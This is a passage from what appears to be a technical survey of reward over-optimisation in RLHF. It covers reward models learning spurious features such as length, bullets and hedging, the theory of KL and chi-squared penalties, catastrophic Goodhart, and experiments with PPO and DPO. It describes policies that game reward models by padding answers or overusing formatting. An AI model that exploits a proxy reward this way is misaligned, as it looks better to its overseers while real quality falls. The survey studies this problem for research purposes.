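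Errors in the labels made behaviour worse even when accuracy on new pairs stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data. Small differences in accuracy therefore don't reliably show which reward model is safer to train on.

The researchers also tried a penalty based on the KL divergence between the policy's behaviour and the reward model's training data. They had to estimate the divergence with another trained model. The robot learned to exploit that model's errors as well, and its behaviour got even worse. The usual KL penalty for language models avoids this problem because developers can calculate an answer's probability under both the policy and the reference policy.

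*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents a benchmark of six simple grid-world tasks with such accidental correlations. In one, an agent has to pick up a key. The keys are mostly yellow in training but can be any colour at test time. In another, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward still water wherever the agent is.

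Results often varied between runs of the same method. On a version of the water task with lava to avoid, policies trained on ordinary reward models averaged a return of 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8 across five runs. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this variation to how often the reward model learned the wrong goal. A single run of a plant-and-flip experiment may therefore make a method look much better or worse than it is.

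### Flipping length and hedging

Recent work on length, hedging and formatting mostly reverses the feature at test time without planting it in training. Examples from earlier sections are the lengthened answers in *JudgmentBench*, the hedged correct answers of Fein and colleagues, and the hard pairs in RM-Bench. These tests show that a bias exists, but they can't show that a particular pattern in the labels caused it.

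Researchers can control a feature without editing any text. *RATE* (2024) sorted film reviews into four groups (long and positive, short and positive, long and negative, short and negative) and drew from them in proportions that set the correlation between length and sentiment to any chosen value. With equal numbers from each group, length does not predict sentiment. With more long positive reviews and short negative ones, a reward model that gives higher scores to positive reviews will appear to reward length.

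Researchers have both planted and reversed other features, mostly in text classification. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), every training review that mentioned food had a sentiment rating of 3 or 4, and the test data reversed the link. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that learns to associate Amazon reviews with positive sentiment and is then applied to Amazon reviews that are mostly negative. A similar experiment on chat answers could tie hedging to correct answers in training and to wrong ones at test time, but researchers seem not to have tried this.

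### How planted artifacts differ from natural ones

Planted artifacts are usually easier to learn than natural ones, because a stock phrase is the same every time, while length varies by degree and often comes with extra content. They also tend to predict the label much more strongly. The preference for longer answers in the WebGPT labels would justify a weight of only 0.23, compared with 2.2 for an artifact that matches the label 90% of the time. Planting experiments can show that reward models are able to learn an artifact and how much damage it does once it stops predicting the label, but not how much of this happens with ordinary labels.

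A reward model may also favour a feature before anyone plants it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between score and length was 0.16 with the original labels. When the researchers swapped half of the labels at random, which left nothing useful to learn, it rose to 0.39, possibly because length is prominent in the language model's internal representation, so even training on random labels affects how the reward model scores it. The two figures use different kinds of correlation, so the size of the rise is approximate. Without a comparison model trained on data in which the feature is not tied to the labels, researchers could mistake this bias for an effect of planting.

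Editing an answer can also change its content. Adding a stock phrase or removing bold markers doesn't change the rest of the text, which may be why researchers plant these features so often. Turning a paragraph into bullets can remove the words that explain how its points relate. Length is harder still to edit, and Wang and colleagues note the difficulty of turning a 100-word answer into an equivalent 50-word one. Sampling from existing text, as in *RATE*, avoids this problem, but long and short reviews may differ in other ways, such as how much detail they give.

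If an edit removes a necessary step or adds a useful fact, the original label may no longer be right. A reward model whose scores contradict that label would then count as biased even if the scores correctly reflected the change. Researchers can reduce this risk by using questions with checkable answers or by asking people to judge the edited versions.

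## What can a KL penalty do in theory?

A KL penalty discourages a pattern more strongly the rarer it is under the reference policy, regardless of whether the pattern improves the response. Bullet points are common under that policy, so they are penalized only lightly, and a penalty strong enough to limit them would also limit many real improvements.

### One surface feature

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generators, uses the formula for the best policy to show that the ratio between two outputs' probabilities is their ratio under the reference policy times exp(reward gap / β).

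The same rule works for groups of answers. Suppose the reference policy uses bullets in a share *p* of its answers to a prompt, and the reward model adds a bonus *b* for them. If the scores of bulleted and plain answers are otherwise spread in the same way, then

odds of bullets after training = p / (1 − p) · exp(b / β).

If *p* = 0.2, the odds start at 0.25. With *b* = 1 and β = 0.5, training multiplies them by exp(2), or about 7.4. This raises the odds to 1.85 and the share from 20% to 65%.

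To find the cost, one can split the answers into two classes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) does this for good and bad answers and shows that the KL divergence divides exactly into a part for the change in the classes' total shares and a part for changes within each class. For bullets, the first part is

q · ln(q / p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)),

where *q* is the new share. A rise from 20% to 65% costs 0.47 nats. The table gives the result for other values of β, with the bonus and the penalty both in points of reward.

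| β | Answers with bullets | Divergence (nats) | Average bonus gained | Penalty paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

A β of 2 keeps bullets close to their original share. But if the reference policy also checks its arithmetic in 20% of answers, and the reward model gives 1 point for that too, the same formula limits checking to 29%.

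The same bonus leaves rarer improvements less common than bullets. If only 2% of the reference policy's answers contain a useful check, a 1-point bonus at β = 0.5 raises that share to 13%, while bullets reach 65%. The check would need a bonus of about 2.25 points to reach 65% too.

The share also varies from prompt to prompt, and the penalty applies to each prompt separately. Suppose the reference policy uses bullets in 39% of its answers to requests for advice and 1% of its answers to simple factual questions. At β = 0.5, these shares rise to 83% and 7%. The penalty therefore keeps bullets fairly rare on prompts where the reference policy almost never used them, but does little to stop them from taking over where they were already frequent.

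He et al. conclude that only outputs with a misleading reward need a KL penalty, and that penalising every output slows real progress. They compare the training reward's ranking of each image with the rankings from two other reward models, and apply the penalty only where the training reward ranks an image unusually high relative to the other two. They find that penalising about 10% of images is enough to prevent reward hacking, their term for a rise in proxy reward while real quality falls. This method relies on the reward models making different mistakes. If all three overrated bulleted answers to the same degree, comparing them would not flag the bullets.

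Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) similarly argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that keeping the policy near its starting point also suppresses useful changes. They leave the KL penalty out of their objective and adjust the reward to allow for errors in the reward model.

### What it costs to use bullets every time

The divergence in the table levels off because a policy can change one feature only so much. A policy that always uses bullets but otherwise leaves its answers unchanged has a divergence of −ln *p*, as in the earlier example of a policy that learned to open every answer with a greeting. For *p* = 0.2, this is 1.6 nats. At Singhal and colleagues' standard β of 0.04, the penalty would be 0.06 points of reward, compared with a gain of 0.8 points from the bonus.

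Best-of-n gives a sense of how small 1.6 nats is. Researchers usually calculate its divergence from the reference policy as

ln n − (n − 1) / n,

which is 1.8 nats for n = 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is an upper bound and not, as many papers had assumed, the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However many outputs one draws, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

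Bullets work the same way if the reward model scores nothing else. The chance that all 16 drafts are plain is 0.8^16, or 3%, so best-of-16 selects a bulleted answer 97% of the time. The actual divergence is 1.4 nats, and it cannot exceed 1.6 for any n. The formula is accurate when every answer has a different score and the same answer is unlikely to be drawn twice. Long chat answers usually come close to meeting these conditions, so best-of-16 with an ordinary reward model diverges by about 1.8 nats in total, part of it due to features other than bullets.

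Beirami and colleagues find very good trade-offs between win rate and divergence with n below 1,000, where the formula gives up to 5.9 nats. A developer could stay well within that range and still get a model that puts bullets in every answer. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions about the model, best-of-n with a suitably chosen n asymptotically matches the best policy under a KL constraint, so best-of-n is not unusually inefficient in its use of divergence.

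The limit of 1.6 nats also assumes a fixed reference policy. Some methods replace it during training, as Zhang and colleagues did in iterative DPO and He and colleagues do in GARDO. If the share of bullets reaches 65% and the trained policy becomes the new reference, a second round at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of bullets by 7.4 again, and the share rises to 93%. Two full rounds at β = 0.5 have the same effect as one at β = 0.25.

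### Length, and harm from too much of it

Length varies by degree, so we calculate with a distribution instead of a share. Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are normally distributed, and the reward model adds *c* points for each standard deviation of extra length. The best policy then writes answers that average *c*/β standard deviations longer, with the same spread as before. The divergence is half the square of that shift, so it is 0.5 nats for a shift of one standard deviation and 2 nats for a shift of two.

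If answer lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 60, raising the mean to 260 words adds 0.5 nats of KL divergence, less than a third of what always using bullets adds. A reward bonus of 0.5 points per standard deviation of length produces this rise at β = 0.5. At β = 0.04, the formula gives a shift of 12.5 standard deviations, to 950 words. Real lengths don't follow a normal distribution that far out, but the calculation suggests that something other than the penalty would stop the growth.

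A KL penalty that applies equally to length and quality can still be useful if extra length does little harm at first and more later. Suppose quality and length vary independently, and the reward model's score rises by 0.3 points per standard deviation of quality and 0.6 per standard deviation of length. Suppose the true reward rises by 1 point per standard deviation of quality and falls by a quarter of the square of the extra length, measured in standard deviations.

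| β | Rise in quality (s.d.) | Rise in length (s.d.) | Divergence (nats) | Change in proxy reward | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.16 | +0.38 | +0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 3 | 5.6 | +2.25 | −0.75 |

Length rises twice as much as quality at every β, because the penalty controls only how far the policy moves, while the reward model determines the direction. In this example the best β is 0.6. Weaker penalties lead to over-optimisation, and below 0.3 the policy is worse than the one it started from. A developer would have to find the best value by measuring the true reward, because the proxy reward keeps rising as β falls.

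### Reward scale, and the sum over tokens

The best policy depends on the reward and β only through r/β. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that multiplying every score by some number therefore has the same effect as dividing β by that number. If two reward models rank all answers identically but one spreads its scores twice as widely, the best policy at β = 0.5 uses bullets in 65% of answers with the narrower scores and 93% with the wider ones. Accuracy tests can't detect the difference in spread because they only check which answer scored higher. Best-of-n is unaffected because it uses only the ranking.

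Some training algorithms rescale the scores. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, and the version that He and colleagues use also divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the answers in a group differ only in that 20% have bullets, the rescaled gap between bulleted and plain answers is 2.5, whether the original bonus was 1 point or 0.01. A slight bias can therefore strongly influence training on prompts where the answers are otherwise equally good.

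A language model writes one token at a time, and the divergence for a complete answer is the sum of the divergences at each token. A change therefore adds much more divergence if it requires many tokens that are unlikely under the reference policy than if it requires only one. Bullets mostly require only one, because once an answer has started a list, the reference policy is likely to continue it, so later bullets add little to the 1.6 nats. By contrast, suppose the reward model gives higher scores for an odd word that the reference policy would use 10% of the time at each of 20 places in an answer. Using it every time adds 2.3 nats per place, or 46 in total.

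*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses this property in a proof about training without known answers, where a model earns reward when its attempts agree. A model could reach agreement by letting its reasoning degenerate. If that changes a constant fraction of the tokens, the KL penalty grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. For the same reason, a KL penalty is better at preventing gibberish than a change of layout.

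The effect of a given β also depends on whether a developer's code sums the divergence over tokens or averages it. If it averages, always using bullets adds 0.008 nats per token in a 200-token answer and 0.004 in a 400-token one. The policy could then reduce the penalty for bullets by writing longer answers.

### When the reward model's errors have heavy tails

The best-known theoretical result on the limits of KL penalties concerns rare, extreme errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and study how often the error is very large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value *x* eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in *x*. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

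*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy almost always behaves normally, but it raises the total share of answers scoring above a very high threshold *t* to about 1/*t*, which adds at least about 1 point to the average. As *t* grows, the policy needs these answers less often.

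The next table shows this for two distributions. In the first, the chance of scoring above *t* is 1/*t*³, and in the second it is exp(−*t*).

| Threshold | Share of answers above it after training | Divergence, power law | Divergence, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats | 1.00 nats |

With the power law, the KL divergence needed for the same gain becomes almost zero. With the exponential distribution, it is about 1 nat at any of these thresholds, because extreme scores become rarer as fast as they become more valuable.

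If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can't have a much higher true reward. The proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the true reward stays where it was. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They note that training won't necessarily find such a policy, since many others also score highly. They think the outcome is more likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust β to reach a target divergence.

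Light tails give a more hopeful result. If the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero. This result relies heavily on independence, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge seems to fail in practice. They give an example in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution and the error is zero on average at every level of true reward. Only mediocre answers, with a true reward between −1 and 1, have any error, and its standard deviation is 2. Answers with extremely high scores are then nearly always mediocre ones with a large error, so selecting for ever higher scores can't push the average true reward above 1.

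*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, which is the gap between the goal and the proxy used to measure it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. It models optimisation as selecting outcomes with a proxy score above a rising threshold, not as training with a KL penalty. If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving as the threshold rises, even if the two are correlated. In an example with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is low, the goal falls to zero.

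The result for normal distributions carries over to a KL penalty, where the best policy changes the average true reward by the covariance between the true and proxy rewards, divided by β. If that covariance is positive, a smaller β always increases the true reward. The covariance can be negative if the error varies more than quality and tends to be largest on poor answers, as it might with a reward model that favors padding. In that case every β lowers the true reward, and a larger β lowers it less.

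### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama 2 chat model. The OpenAssistant scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal. An outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens harder to interpret, but they were still consistent with a light tail.

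Random samples seldom include the most extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling scored very highly. These strings gained little reward and were extraordinarily unlikely under Llama. A policy that used the best string in 1% of its answers would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points.

This is reasonable evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and larger or newer reward models may behave differently. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tail of the reward, not of the error, though they argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error. They observe that over-optimisation still occurs in experiments with small reward models, which their theorem would rule out if errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. They think the errors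 most likely depend on quality.

A reward bonus for bullets can't cause the catastrophic Goodhart in the heavy-tail theorem, because the bonus is bounded. In the example above, it is at most 1 point, and a fifth of the reference policy's answers already earn it. But the light-tail theorem doesn't rule out overuse of bullets. Under that theorem, quality eventually rises as β falls, and a policy could improve its reasoning while putting bullets in every answer. Finding light tails in a reward model therefore doesn't show whether the penalty will limit a common artifact.

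### Chi-squared penalties

Some researchers have proposed replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster as answers become less likely under the reference policy. Instead of averaging the logarithm of the probability ratio, it averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1:

χ² = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − 1,

where the average is over the policy's answers. For a policy that always uses a feature the reference policy uses 20% of the time, χ² is 4 and the KL divergence is 1.6. If the reference policy uses the feature once in a thousand answers, the figures are 999 and 6.9.

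Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive this penalty from an assumption about the proxy reward. They assume that it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward across the reference policy's behaviour. If gains are measured in standard deviations of the reference policy's scores, then for any policy that only gives answers the reference policy could give,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)).

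Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the proxy reward rises by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.27 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −1.46, so the true reward might fall. The bound is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that maximises the bound can't have a lower true reward than the reference policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues say that this avoids reward hacking, which they define as ending up below the reference policy in true reward. They don't promise an improvement. The guarantee also allows a policy to exploit an artifact, for example by adding useless but harmless bullets to every answer, because its true reward has not fallen below the reference policy's. To set the penalty's strength according to the theory, a developer needs to know ρ, which requires some measure of the true reward.

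In the language-model experiment, a small reward model supplied the proxy reward and a larger one stood in for the true reward. For each penalty, the table shows the median of five runs at its best strength.

| Training | True reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

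Either penalty prevented the collapse. The chi-squared penalty did slightly better, but the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. If the larger reward model also favours bullets or length, some of the measured improvement would be exploitation.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to DPO. Its method, χPO, replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio in the DPO formula with the ratio plus its logarithm, which is equivalent to using the KL and χ² penalties together. If rewards range from 0 to R, a KL penalty lets an answer become up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as before, while χPO limits the increase to a factor of roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000 with the KL penalty and 11 with χPO.

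The effect on a surface feature depends on how common the feature is. The next table applies both formulas to a feature with a 1-point bonus, assuming that answers differ only in that feature.

| Share under the reference policy | β | Share with a KL penalty | Share with the combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 65% | 38% |
| 20% | 0.1 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
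| 0.1% | 0.1 | 96% | 0.9% |

At β = 0.1, the combined penalty keeps the rare feature below 1%, whereas a KL penalty alone would let it become dominant. The choice of penalty makes almost no difference for the common feature at that β. A developer could limit bullets with a larger β, but that would again suppress improvements that are as common as bullets.

Huang and colleagues designed χPO for errors caused by too few labels. In their main example, the reference policy gives a safe answer worth 0.5 half the time. Two other answers are so rare that they may never appear in the labelled data. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the reward model swaps these values. If each makes up 5% of the reference policy's answers and β is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty gives the worthless answer 94% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.03. Under the combined penalty, the best policy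 gives the worthless answer 26% of the time and averages 0.36, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy.

Under the general guarantee for χPO, the number of labels it needs to do nearly as well as some target policy depends on how well the reference policy's answers cover that target. DPO may need far more labels, because the number it needs depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

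In this guarantee, the true reward is whatever reward generates the labels through the Bradley-Terry formula. If labelers choose bulleted answers regardless of content, that preference is part of the "true" reward, and a policy that adds bullets to every answer counts as better. More labels from the same people would then help χPO learn to use bullets more reliably.

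## What happens when the KL penalty is raised in training?

Raising the KL penalty can keep answers shorter, but it also limits real improvements, and in some experiments it doesn't shorten answers at all. Several of the main studies measure only overall reward, which can't show whether a policy exploited length or some other artifact. Most studies that measure an artifact measure length, so there is much less evidence on formatting and hedging.

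### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as the labeler to avoid the cost of human labels. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, and then trained policies to score well on the smaller models. They treated the gold score as the true reward and the smaller model's score as the proxy, so they could track both throughout training.

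The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With PPO, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − β′ log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β′ are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. (β′ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β.) The curve peaks where log d = α/β′ − 1. If α is 1 and β′ is 0.4, for example, the gold score has risen by 1.8 at a divergence of 20 nats, by only 1.4 at 60 nats, and is back where it started at 148. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β′, so a policy could move further from its starting point before the gold score began to fall.

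Most of these runs had no KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues also trained a policy with several penalty strengths and plotted the gold score against the divergence. The runs all followed the same curve. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on it, much as stopping the training early would have.

Stopping early is useful only if the policy ends up near the peak of the true reward, which a developer can't find without measuring that reward. In this experiment, the penalty also gave policies a higher proxy score at the same divergence, without a measurable gain in the gold score. The higher proxy score is expected in theory, because a policy that maximises the proxy reward minus a KL penalty has the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence.

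Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They trained with PPO, which itself limits how fast the policy changes. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why. A KL penalty might therefore make more difference in an algorithm that lacks PPO's limit.

The experiment measures overall reward, so it provides little evidence about artifacts. If the gold model gave higher scores to long answers, a policy that learned to pad its answers would have gained "true" reward. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out errors in human labels, such as when a labeler chooses an answer that only appears to do what they wanted. They mention in a footnote that, in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when short ones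 would have been better.

### Tripling the penalty and measuring length

Singhal and colleagues tested the effect on length by repeating their PPO runs with β raised from 0.04 to 0.12. They found that larger values interfered with training. The table gives the average answer length in tokens.

| Dataset | Before training | Standard penalty (β = 0.04) | Stronger penalty (β = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
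| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 |

The stronger penalty removed 85% of the growth in length on WebGPT and none of it on RLCD. On Stack, answers were close to the maximum length with either penalty, so the result is hard to interpret.

By the formula for normally distributed lengths, tripling β should cut the growth in length to a third. Growth would then be about 43 tokens on WebGPT and 12 on RLCD, but it was actually 20 and 38. The formula assumes that training reaches the best policy for its β, and these runs of 150 to 200 steps may not have reached it. The results also appear to come from single runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

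The stronger penalty had a downside on all three datasets. The next table shows the reward model's average score, the share of comparisons that the β = 0.12 policy won against the β = 0.04 policy, and the share of the gain in score that was not due to longer answers. OpenAI models judged the comparisons.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | −0.45 | 0.05 | 4.4 |
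| Score, β = 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 5.5 |
| Score, β = 0.12 | −0.06 | 0.30 | 5.2 |
| Wins against β = 0.04 | 45% | 45% | 43% |
| Non-length share, β = 0.04 | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Non-length share, β = 0.12 | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

The original models, before any PPO, won 42%, 42% and 37% of comparisons against the standard policy. By this measure, training with the stronger penalty improved the models less than half as much as standard training did. On WebGPT, the judges may have preferred the standard policy's answers because they were longer. Length can't explain the result on RLCD, where the two policies' answers were about equally long.

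The rise in the non-length share on WebGPT looks like a success for the penalty, but the non-length gain itself hardly changed, from 0.02 to 0.03 points. Its share rose because the total gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20. On RLCD, the non-length gain fell by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12, while the gain from length fell by less than a third. The penalty therefore suppressed length more than other changes on one dataset and less on another. (The gains in this analysis differ somewhat from those implied by the average scores in the table, so small differences are not reliable.)

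Singhal and colleagues also tried discouraging length directly, by adding

(1 − length / N) · σ

to the reward, where N is a target length and σ is the recent spread of the reward model's scores. On RLCD, this policy averaged 72 tokens, compared with 97 for the policy with the stronger KL penalty. The two had the same average score and almost the same win rate against standard PPO (44% and 43%). On WebGPT and Stack, however, training with the length term failed to raise the score at all.

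On WebGPT, rescaling the reward model's scores by their recent average and spread did about as well as the KL penalty. The resulting answers were 128 tokens long, scored −0.05, and won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. None of these changes to PPO brought answers back to their original length, and all of them lowered the reward model's score.

### When the penalty improved length-only training

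When Singhal and colleagues rewarded only length, the KL penalty seemed to improve quality on RLCD, where the win rate was clearly higher with the penalty. The differences on WebGPT and Stack were small enough to be due to chance.

The penalty also affected how long the answers became.

| Dataset | Target length | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 156 | 118 | 167 |
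| Stack | 250 | 252 | 248 |
| RLCD | 120 | 98 | 163 |

On WebGPT and RLCD, answers stayed below the target length with the penalty and exceeded it without. The shorter answers did at least as well in the comparisons, even though the judges were models that may favour longer answers.

These results are compatible with those from ordinary PPO. With a length-only reward, only the KL penalty keeps the policy's text sensible. A learned reward model already gives low scores to some kinds of bad text, so the penalty is less needed, and it also limits improvements that would raise the reward model's score.

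### Comparing policies at the same length

A stronger KL penalty can shorten answers just by keeping the policy close to its starting point. To see whether it does more than that, researchers can compare the quality of policies whose answers are equally long. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *ODIN* for many combinations of training settings.

They started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model whose answers averaged 220 tokens, and trained it on a reward model that had learned from human labels. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 prompts with Vicuna's own. The researchers calculated a win score,

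50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / comparisons,

and plotted it against average length. A setting is better if it reaches a higher win score at the same length, because a judge's preference for length then can't explain the difference.

The PPO runs used KL coefficients (β) from 0.0025 to 0.02. The higher values kept responses from growing excessively long, but the policies stayed closer to Vicuna and had worse win scores. The best results came from smaller values of β.

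β had little effect once the researchers also clipped the reward, treating any score above a set limit as equal to the limit. Clipping removes the extra reward for extreme answers, so it may have some of the same effect as the penalty. But it needed careful tuning, and a very low limit stopped the policy from learning from good answers.

Other settings improved the trade-off between win score and length more clearly. Without reward clipping, a tighter limit on each PPO step raised the best win scores at a given length by about 2.5 points. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward for each token also helped. The researchers found no simple rule for choosing the settings together.

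Most policies trained with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm, gave answers averaging more than 225 tokens. The researchers therefore tried ten more values of β, from 0.005 to 0.0095, to get answers of different lengths. Controlling length with β this way requires someone to check the length and adjust β, because the right value depends on the reward model and the other settings.

### DPO with a small KL budget

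DPO has no separate KL penalty, but its β works similarly, since lowering it lets the policy move further from the reference policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested seven values of β in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same implicit reward with different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with ones written by people.

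Win rates rose with divergence up to a point and then fell, as they had in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. With low β, the largest models did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse as the divergence continued to grow. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. The curve Gao and colleagues found for PPO also fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

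Rafailov and colleagues then measured how closely each policy's changes followed answer length. For answers to new prompts, they took the log ratio in DPO's implicit reward, which compares an answer's probability under the trained policy and the reference model, and tested how much of its variation length could explain.

Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in policies with smaller KL budgets, which training kept closer to the reference policy. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity or limited room to change relies more on simple features such as length.

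This result is evidence against the idea that a strong KL penalty removes length bias first and leaves the useful changes. It does not mean that a stronger penalty made the answers longer. If the policy has hardly changed, its answers may be only slightly longer, even if length explains most of the change.

The formula for the best policy doesn't predict this result. In that formula, the log ratio equals r/β minus a constant for each prompt, so changing β should rescale it without changing which features it depends on. Perhaps policies learn to use length early in training, and a tight KL budget stops them before they learn much else. The PPO runs by Singhal and colleagues are inconclusive, since the share of the gain due to length fell from 98% to 85% on WebGPT but rose from 73% to 81% on RLCD.

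Rafailov and colleagues also trained a model with an extra term that discouraged length. This improved length-corrected win rates, but the model did worse than ordinary DPO at small KL budgets. It also still over-optimised as its KL divergence grew, so the policies were evidently exploiting something besides length, though the experiment doesn't show what.

### Counting the same number of tokens

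DPO uses the log ratio for a whole answer, which is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so a longer answer has more terms in the sum. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that this biases DPO towards long answers, in addition to any bias in the labels.

Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and each token has become slightly more likely, with a log ratio of 0.01. The log ratios sum to 3 for the chosen answer and 1 for the rejected one, so DPO computes a gap of 2 (before multiplying by β) in favour of the chosen answer, although the policy has changed equally per token in both. If the chosen answer were the shorter one, the same change would produce a gap of 2 in favour of the rejected answer.

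Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, does not change β but changes how training counts the divergence. It picks the same number of tokens at random from each answer. In this example, it would use all 100 tokens of the shorter answer and a random 100 of the longer one. Both totals would then be 1, so the gap would be zero.

Lu and colleagues also argue that pairs with a longer chosen answer influence training more because DPO overestimates their gap. This claim is less certain. A longer answer adds more terms to each update, but DPO gives a pair less weight as its gap grows.

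To test the effect of length, the researchers made two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. The 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model averaged 49.7% on five benchmarks before training on these pairs. After DPO on the set with shorter chosen answers, its average fell to 40.6%, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 37.2% to 6.0%. With SamPO on the same pairs, the average was 49.7%. SamPO changes only how the tokens are counted, so this is good evidence that the sum over tokens caused most of the decline.

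The effect on ordinary preference data was less consistent. The table compares DPO and SamPO on average length and on win rates judged by GPT-4. The first two models have length-corrected win rates from AlpacaEval 2. Pythia's win rate is uncorrected and compares it with the same model before preference training.

| Model and training data | Length with DPO (tokens) | Length with SamPO (tokens) | Win rate with DPO | Win rate with SamPO |
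|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2, UltraFeedback | 372 | 339 | 15.0% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | 422 | 375 | 23.2% | 32.0% |
| Pythia, Anthropic's data | 250 | 113 | 74.5% | 82.8% |
| Pythia, Reddit summaries | 54 | 70 | 61.0% | 65.7% |

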